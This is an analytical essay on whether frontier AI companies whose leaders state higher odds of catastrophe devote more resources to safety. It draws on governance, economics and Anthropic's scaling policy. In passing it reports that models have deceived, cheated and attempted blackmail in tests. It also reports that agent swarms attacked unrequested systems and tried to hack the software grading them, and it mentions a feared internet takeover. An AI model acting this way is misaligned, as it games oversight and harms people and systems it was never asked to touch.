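# Do frontier AI companies whose leaders state higher odds of catastrophe spend more on safety?

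## What is being compared, and why it might reveal belief

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Several of their leaders have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, including human extinction, and some have put a percentage on it. These companies also employ researchers to try to prevent that outcome, but mostly don't disclose how much money and computing power they give them. Elon Musk's case doesn't fit well with the natural guess that the leaders who state the highest odds run the companies that try hardest to prevent catastrophe. His estimate of the chance of doom, around 20% according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is among the highest from anyone running a major AI company. But the expert panel behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute issues about twice a year, gave his company,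 xAI, a failing grade.

One mismatch proves little, since Musk may be the exception. A fuller test is to rank five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) by how great their leaders say the danger is, rank them again by how much they devote to reducing it, and check whether the two rankings agree.

### The five companies and who controls their budgets

Shareholders rarely vote on a research budget. They elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what gets funded. A leader is therefore freest to spend according to their beliefs when nobody can remove that leader.

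Musk is closest to that position. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, names Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, with enough votes to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

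Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta through a class of stock that carries ten votes a share. Meta's frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is a division of the company and depends on the funding he allots to it.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is an independent company led by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Control is more spread out than at SpaceX or Meta. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. A holding company owned by Amodei and six other co-founders holds that share, and if most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's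 shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against its shareholders' interests (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

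OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also independent. Sam Altman runs it under a board appointed by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The board exercised this kind of oversight in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but it took him back within days.

Of the leaders compared, Google DeepMind's has the least control over his lab's budget. Demis Hassabis heads the lab, but he answers to the management of its owner, Alphabet, which is also Google's parent company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the three labs inside larger firms typically receive an allocation of computing power from the parent, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent theirs from cloud companies. So a small safety budget at Google DeepMind might reflect Alphabet's view of the danger rather than Hassabis's. At xAI, it is much harder to attribute the budget to anyone but Musk.

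### What the terms mean

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios points out that some people use it to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but are no longer in control. The same person would give a higher number under the broader definition. Speakers can also differ over the period they have in mind and whether their number assumes that people will do substantial safety work in the meantime. None of them has a method for arriving at the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts it at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess.

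*Stated odds* are the probability of AI catastrophe that a company leader has given in public, or the words the leader used instead of a number. The term covers these statements whether or not the leader believes them.

*Safety work* covers research, testing and safeguards that aim to stop AI systems from causing severe harm. Examples include checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, studying a model's inner workings for signs of deception, and building filters that block dangerous requests. Companies draw the boundary differently, and many activities are hard to classify. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made content but would do little against a system that had escaped human control. A company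 that counts all of this as safety will report a bigger effort than one that counts only research on catastrophe, even if their staff do the same work.

*Relative safety resourcing* is the share of a company's computing power, staff or money that goes to safety work. For computing power, this share depends heavily on which total is used. *R&D compute* is the computing power a company uses to develop and study models, rather than to serve customers. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If safety researchers get 4 units, their share is 4% of all computing power but 10% of R&D compute. The share of R&D compute is the better guide to priorities, because the share of all computing power would fall if the company added computing power to serve more customers, even if the safety team still had its 4 units.

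Outsiders struggle to estimate even each company's total computing power. Epoch AI is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's computing power supports Google's ordinary business instead of frontier AI. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is unclear whether to count the chips that Amazon, Google or Microsoft use to run the two companies' models for their own cloud customers, a choice that can change the estimates by around 10% to 25%. Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who uses the computing power either. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, so some of the chips in Musk's data centres should count towards Anthropic's total.

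Where a company discloses no spending figures, the comparison has to use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the number of safety papers the company publishes or the grades outsiders give it.

### Why a share and an amount can disagree

Suppose a small lab spends $1 billion a year on research, including $200 million on safety, while a larger lab spends $10 billion, including $500 million on safety. The larger lab spends two and a half times as much on safety, but the smaller lab gives it a larger share of its research budget, 20% compared with 5%. Each lab could publicize the measure that favors it.

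A single company's safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If, hypothetically, safety work had received 20% of the first figure and 1% of the second, the amount would have risen from about $87 million to about $400 million a year.

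The share of its resources that a company devotes to safety is usually better evidence of its leader's beliefs than the total amount, because the share shows how much the leader is willing to give up. Chips used for safety experiments are unavailable for training the next model, and giving up a fifth of them is a much larger sacrifice than giving up a hundredth. The total amount also matters, because some safety problems may cost roughly the same to solve whoever works on them. A rich company could then do everything its leader thought necessary with a small share of its budget. This argument is weaker if larger and more capable models need more testing and more safeguards, since the cost of safety would then grow with the company.

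### Why economists weigh actions above words

Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they choose when choosing one thing means giving up another. Paul Samuelson set out this idea, called *revealed preference*, in 1938. With some extra assumptions, choices can also be used to infer beliefs, and insurance is the standard example.

Suppose a homeowner tells the neighbours that the river is bound to flood soon. Full flood cover on the homeowner's $400,000 house costs $1,200 a year, so the policy breaks even on average if the yearly chance of losing the house is $1,200 divided by $400,000, or 0.3%. Most people dislike large losses enough to pay somewhat more than the average loss, so a homeowner who turns the policy down seems to think the chance is below 0.3%, despite what they told the neighbours. Buying the policy is less informative, because a nervous person might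 buy it while believing the chance was only 0.1%. A homeowner may also refuse because they are short of cash, doubt that the insurer would pay, or expect the government to cover the loss.

A safety budget resembles the premium because the company gives up something now to reduce a loss later. But an insurance policy has a known payout, while nobody knows how much another $100 million of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so a safety budget has no equivalent of the 0.3% line. An outsider therefore cannot infer a leader's p(doom) from one company's budget, but can compare companies facing roughly the same technology and ask whether those with more worried leaders spend more.

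The homeowner's remark to the neighbours is what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry real information when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, but that it carries less as their interests diverge. A neighbour who sells sandbags is therefore less worth listening to about the river than one with no stake in the matter. Stated odds are close to pure cheap talk in one respect, because they are hard to prove wrong. A 20% chance of disaster is compatible with both disaster and its absence.

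Promises fall between talk and action, depending on how hard they are to break. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Outsiders can learn little more from a pledge that a company can easily withdraw than from a remark. In the same review, the institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offer public reassurance that does not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a reason to doubt reassuring statements, but it does not settle whether alarming ones deserve the same suspicion.

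A *costly signal* is an action expensive enough that someone without the belief would be unlikely to take it. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market, in which a degree can help employers identify stronger candidates even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that weaker candidates find it harder to get. The test for safety spending is whether it would still make sense for a leader who did not believe in the danger. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to a company in sales and recruitment. A $30 million safety programme would then pay for itself whatever the leader believed, so funding it is not evidence of belief. A $300 million programme would lose $200 million for a leader who does not believe in the danger, but for one who does, the reduction in risk may be worth more than that loss. If the programme costs *c*, the reputation is worth *b*,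 and a believer puts a further value *v* on the safety itself, the spending distinguishes believers from others only when *b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

In practice, *b* is the hard part because safe models are easier to sell to banks and hospitals, and good researchers may prefer to work where they feel comfortable about the risks. A fair amount of safety spending could therefore have ordinary business reasons.

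### The possible results

The comparison uses a *rank correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two orderings of the same companies agree. The common version, due to Charles Spearman, ranks each company once by its leader's stated odds of catastrophe and once by its safety effort. For five companies without ties, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

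A positive correlation would mean that companies whose leaders state higher odds of catastrophe tend to devote more to safety, and a negative one would mean that they tend to devote less. If the correlation were near zero, knowing a leader's stated odds would not help predict where the company ranks in safety effort.

With only five companies, one can largely determine the rank correlation. If the company whose leader states the highest odds comes last in safety effort, and the other four are in the same order on both measures, the squared differences in rank are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to 20, which gives a correlation of zero.

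## Sincere warning or publicity: two readings of the stated odds

Comparing the leaders' odds with their budgets is worthwhile only if people who disagree about the leaders' sincerity expect different results. Events in September 2026 gave them grounds to disagree. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei published an essay the same month calling for slower AI development, and that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Some people took all this as insiders admitting that their own technology frightened them, while others noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping to sell shares to the public.

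### What Amodei has warned about

Much of the argument over sincerity concerns Amodei's essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate and ten times as fast as everyone else. He wrote that a national security adviser would worry that this country might attack its neighbours, lend its skills to terrorists, serve a dictator, put most workers out of a job, or change the world so quickly that something unforeseen went wrong.

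He takes a middle position on whether AI systems might turn against people. He rejects the claim that training inevitably makes them seek power, because he thinks it rests on a vague argument about incentives. But models have already deceived, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests, and developers cannot reliably predict what strange behaviour training will produce. Some of that behaviour could be persistent and destructive in a much more capable system. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively.

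In January, Amodei favoured modest policies: laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, export controls to keep advanced chips out of China, and stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew. He called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on regardless. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello.

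By September Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the software grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

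Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that limiting the pace of progress does not mean halting it.

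This change of mind invites suspicion because it came about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. But it is at least consistent with the January essay's position that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, and Amodei names the evidence that changed his mind.

### The case that the leaders mean it

Several leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. The participants included the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped competing AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he asked for in September 2026.

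Altman's record is also long but less consistent. The journalist Garrison Lovely traced it in late 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely suspects that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation contributed to this shift, though he allows that Altman may simply have changed his mind.

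Altman warned less about catastrophe as his business grew, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such warnings are good for business. He did come to support pacing in 2026, when OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing. Someone who sees the warnings as publicity could say they had become useful again, but would then have to explain why they were bad for sales in 2024 and good for them two years later.

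Lovely also tested the conspiracy theory against the rest of the industry. If talk of extinction served the interests of big technology companies, their chief executives should promote it most. He found that Musk was the only current leader of such a company who said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical".

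Zuckerberg seems to have thought that the warnings would harm his company. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invites Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to conclude that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

However, Lovely's test doesn't account for differences in how companies fund their AI work. Microsoft and Meta can pay for it with profits from their other businesses, while a young lab must persuade outsiders to invest billions. Talk of catastrophe might therefore help Anthropic and OpenAI without helping Microsoft. Google DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because its executives have also said publicly that AI could lead to extinction, even though its money comes from Alphabet.

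The warnings also carry legal risks. A negligence case depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, so a chief executive who has spent years predicting that harm in public has made the plaintiff's case easier to prove. Yet in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that complying with a new AI law should not shield companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress. A company that wanted only to look responsible would have good reason to ask for a liability shield and for limits on state laws.

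In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of a quarrel about safety, which they felt its leaders were not taking seriously. Alexander, drawing on reporting in *The New Yorker*, describes an early round of the dispute. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The break suggests that the founders cared enough about safety to leave over it. But they left to start a competing company that has since made them extremely rich, so it is hard to call their departure a sacrifice. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, the financial motive is weaker, but ambition could still be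 a motive.

Amodei also points to measures that add to Anthropic's expenses or slow its work. In some of its models, the filters that block help with biological weapons make up nearly 5% of the cost of running the model. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to speed up its research on more capable ones.

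The delay is more likely to be a costly signal. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. He announced it less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the offering. But Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, which it would want to do for commercial reasons even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

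Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving. These costly signals show that some insiders are sincere, but they are much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed.

Current employees express similar worries. In July 2026 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Many of them presumably own shares and so have a financial interest. Alexander therefore puts more weight on researchers outside the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction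 or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Someone with nothing to sell could therefore easily have this fear, though the survey doesn't prove that Altman or Musk shares it.

Dave Karpf's support for the sincere reading is more surprising, because he has little sympathy for the industry. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, a newsletter published two days before Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) wrote that the latest alarm from insiders "isn't just marketing hype" and that they believe what they are saying. He added that this gives nobody else a reason to believe it. In his view, Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but he would not say the same of Altman or Musk.

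### Danger as advertising

In one version of the publicity reading, companies use the warnings to advertise how powerful their product is. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives a mild form of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He says AI companies are spending enormous sums on a business that may not be profitable, and must convince investors and customers that the technology is good enough to justify the spending. Few things sound more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and if it can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

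Richard Seymour makes a harsher accusation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Quartz similarly described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

The best evidence for the publicity reading is that the warnings have not deterred investors. Anthropic completed a record share offering within months of its chief executive's warning that AI agents might seize the internet. Investors would presumably have stayed away if they had thought he was describing an ordinary product defect.

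Alexander answers that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, so they cannot have invented them to sell shares. This refutes the idea that the fear began as a sales pitch, but it doesn't refute Serazio, who says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. He accepts that the danger may be real, and on his account Amodei can be sincere and still benefit. Seymour's accusation is harder to reconcile with the record from 2013.

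Serazio's own research raises a further difficulty for the publicity reading. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter, and they don't mention extinction. The warnings may be meant for investors instead, but Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, and a company trying to win over a hostile public would be unlikely to tell it that the product might kill everyone.

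Some critics worry less that the warnings help sales than that they push other issues out of the news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war, while technology executives grow very rich. She may be right that the warnings draw attention away from these issues, but honest warnings would do the same, so her objection doesn't help to decide whether the leaders believe their own odds.

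### Rules that burden rivals

In the other version of the publicity reading, the audience is legislators, and the leaders talk about catastrophe to obtain rules that will burden their competitors more than their own companies. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. If the law required audits costing $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on audits, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

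The idea has supporters across the political spectrum. Lovely found that critics on the left popularised the broader claim of an industry conspiracy, and that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up variants of it. He describes Yann LeCun, for years a leading AI researcher at Meta, as one of the loudest critics accusing AI companies of spreading fear to capture their regulators. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, so he too has an interest in the matter.

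Karpf makes the most detailed case against Amodei. He argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that it already does, so it would have little to change while its competitors caught up. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals as soon as they get in its way.

Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works among its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them, and one who earns the same will probably be paid with money from Anthropic's backers. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He says bank supervisors can do their job because the government sends them and can impose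 heavy fines.

Some of this criticism fits the record badly. Amodei writes that Anthropic pushed to exempt smaller companies from the transparency laws in California and New York. A company that wanted fixed costs to crush start-ups would do the opposite. He also agrees with Karpf that voluntary monitoring is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

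Karpf's central observation holds, because Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large labs. But the observation also fits a sincere company. A company that believed testing prevents disasters would test its own models first and then ask the government to make everyone else do the same. Support for rules that hurt the company asking for them would help distinguish sincerity from publicity. Amodei's position on liability is one example. A speed limit may be another, since Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and a limit that applies only to the most advanced models would give the others time to catch up. Support for export controls on chips fits both readings, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and someone who feared an AI-powered dictatorship would also recommend them.

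The behaviour of the other companies is a bigger problem for this version. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, a Californian bill that Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. If their leaders had been talking about catastrophe to get regulation, they would have had good reason to support the bill. A defender of the theory could reply that they wanted different rules, and Karpf says Amodei supports only rules that favour his company. But the theory would then be consistent with almost any position a company took on any bill.

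Another objection to pacing does not depend on anyone's motives. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), who shares many of Amodei's concerns, complains that treating the technology as too dangerous for general use leaves a few American corporations in control of it. He prefers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If Amodei is right about the danger, this remedy has a serious drawback, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

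### Whether the numbers mean anything

Both readings assume that a stated probability is informative, if only about the speaker's marketing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thinks this overrates the numbers and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She was responding to Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

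Shendruk doesn't think asking more people helps. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 experts in AI and forecasting. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75% in nearly every group. The highest group median, from specialists in threats to humanity's survival, was 4.75%. Shendruk says these numbers are baseless, and so is their average. She also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

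This argument is strong against treating a leader's p(doom) as a measurement of the danger, but much weaker against treating it as a report of what the leader believes. People often insure their houses on a hunch. If a chief executive sincerely has a hunch that the odds of catastrophe are 20%, the company's safety budget should reflect it to some degree, even if the true figure is 0.1%.

Shendruk's point does make the comparison rougher. When people choose their numbers without a method, the difference between 15% and 20% may reflect only the speaker's mood or the wording of the question, so a ranking that depends on it is unreliable. The difference between Musk's warnings and Zuckerberg's dismissals is much more reliable. Details also get lost easily as people repeat the figures. Shendruk herself changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030" a few paragraphs later.

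Amodei objects to the numbers for a different reason. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A leader who thinks this way could state low odds either because they think the danger is small or because they expect people to deal with it.

### Critics who take the odds at face value

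Other critics accept that the leaders are sincere and find their conduct more alarming for that reason. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is grave and supports much of what Amodei proposes, but he doubts Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, the company adopts good safety practices, job candidates and customers reward it, and competitors feel pressure to copy those practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

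Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but not the overall trade-off. He argues that Anthropic has to lead to raise other companies' standards most effectively, and that leading speeds up the race to build superintelligence. That might be worthwhile if its safety practices were good enough to copy, but he considers even the best of them "woefully inadequate". He also disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

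Karpf reaches a similar conclusion, although he doesn't believe that superintelligence is about to kill anyone. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it clearly comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

Amodei defends continuing to build by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while others carried on. Even if this is a good reason to keep building, it is not a reason for a company to devote only a small share of its resources to safety while it does so.

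### What each reading predicts about safety spending

If the leaders mean what they say, companies whose leaders state higher odds should devote a larger share of their resources to safety, most reliably where the leader controls the budget. Meta should be near the bottom. Anthropic and xAI should be near the top, xAI because Musk says he is very worried and few people could overrule him. Google DeepMind is harder to place because Alphabet sets its budget. A sincere leader should also pay for work that outsiders never see, such as monitoring the company's own systems and running unpublished experiments. Anthropic's share should have grown since September 2026, and OpenAI's should have fallen as Altman became more optimistic.

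If the warnings are advertising, there is no particular reason for the share spent on safety to rise with the stated odds. Musk can make a product sound powerful just by talking about its dangers, without funding any safety research. Companies that did spend money on safety would spend it mainly on what customers, journalists and investors notice. Anthropic and OpenAI might do well on published papers and outside grades while giving safety researchers little computing power. The main complication is that Anthropic might spend as much as a company that believed its own warnings, just to protect its reputation for caution.

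The regulatory version also predicts high spending at Anthropic, so a high total there would not count against it. Most of the money would go to the testing, audits and evaluators that the company wants the law to require, and much less to research that no law is likely to mention. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company fought SB 1047, so this version gives little reason to expect much safety spending at these three developers beyond what existing rules and customers require.

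Mowshowitz objects to the level of effort on safety, which a rank correlation cannot measure because it compares only the order of the companies. If the five companies gave safety 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of their R&D compute, in the order of their leaders' stated odds, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the company with the most worried leader would still use 95% of that compute for other work.

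## Why a leader who means it might still spend little on safety

A third view is that leaders believe the odds they state, but that two things keep safety spending low. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a more reckless one, and the person who states the odds may not decide what the company spends. In either case, a small safety budget would be weak evidence that a leader doesn't believe the stated odds.

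### When more safety work raises the risk

Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if their own company stays ahead and at 35% if a less careful rival takes the lead. They think each outcome is equally likely, so the overall risk is 30%. The leader considers moving some computing power to safety from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. This would lower the risk if the company stays ahead from 25% to 22%. But the company would also develop new models more slowly, and its chance of staying ahead would fall from 50% to 30%. The overall risk would then be

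0.3 × 22% + 0.7 × 35% = 31.1%.

The extra safety work has made catastrophe slightly more likely. Moving computing power to safety reduces the risk only if the company's chance of staying ahead remains above 5/13, or about 38%. A leader who expects the chance to fall below that should leave the computing power where it is, however frightened they are.

This reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on the leader's opinion of the rival. If the leader put the risk from a rival's lead below 29.5%, instead of at 35%, the same move would reduce the overall risk. At least four of the five leaders would be wrong if they all believed their own company was the most careful. Leaders have a motive to think badly of their rivals, because it justifies both running the company and keeping its chips on capability research.

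The example also assumes that rivals learn nothing from the company's safety work. If the company published its findings and they lowered the risk under a rival from 35% to 33%, the overall risk would be 29.7%. The move would then be worth making even though the company would probably lose its lead.

A bigger problem is that a leader can use the racing argument to defend almost any budget. A company that gives safety 1% of its R&D compute can say it would lose its lead at 2%, and a company that gives 10% can say the same about 11%. Outsiders cannot check either claim, but they can check whether the leader's behavior fits the argument. A leader who believes the argument should spend more on safety when the company is comfortably ahead, publish safety findings that rivals could use, and support rules that bind everyone.

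The argument is therefore less convincing when the front-runner makes it, and Karpf sees Anthropic as the front-runner. Companies also have some room to stop on their own despite competition. Altman said that a security breach by OpenAI's own agents had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's six-week training delay is another example.

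### Promises that depend on competitors

The result is different if the rival also moves computing power to safety. If this lowers the risk by three points whichever company leads, and doesn't change either company's chance of leading, the overall risk falls to 27%, the average of 22% and 32%. Both companies' leaders would welcome doing this together, but neither would want to go first.

The two companies might even keep the bargain. A company that returned to its old budget while its rival kept the new one would have a 70% chance of leading, and the overall risk would be 27.1%, slightly higher than if both had kept their word. But because the difference is so small, a leader who also wanted the profits of winning would be tempted to cheat. That temptation makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off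 if they all slowed down.

Anthropic has built this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of AI capability, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

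Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

In an appendix introduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic ties its promises of delay to what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant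 lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its safeguards match theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation in the example above. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Anthropic's policy includes a check on self-serving guesses about rivals. When the risk from the whole industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy,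 can approve it. But Anthropic's own staff draft the comparison, and the company admits it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which case applies.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change other than competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone. It had implemented the existing safeguards, including filters against biological weapons, by itself and at reasonable cost. The racing argument therefore mainly excused Anthropic from sacrifices it expected to face later.

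Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with breaking its commitments openly, but says it now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher about the retreat at Anthropic and three other companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they called it "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If companies base their standards on one another's, a retreat by some can lead others to retreat too.

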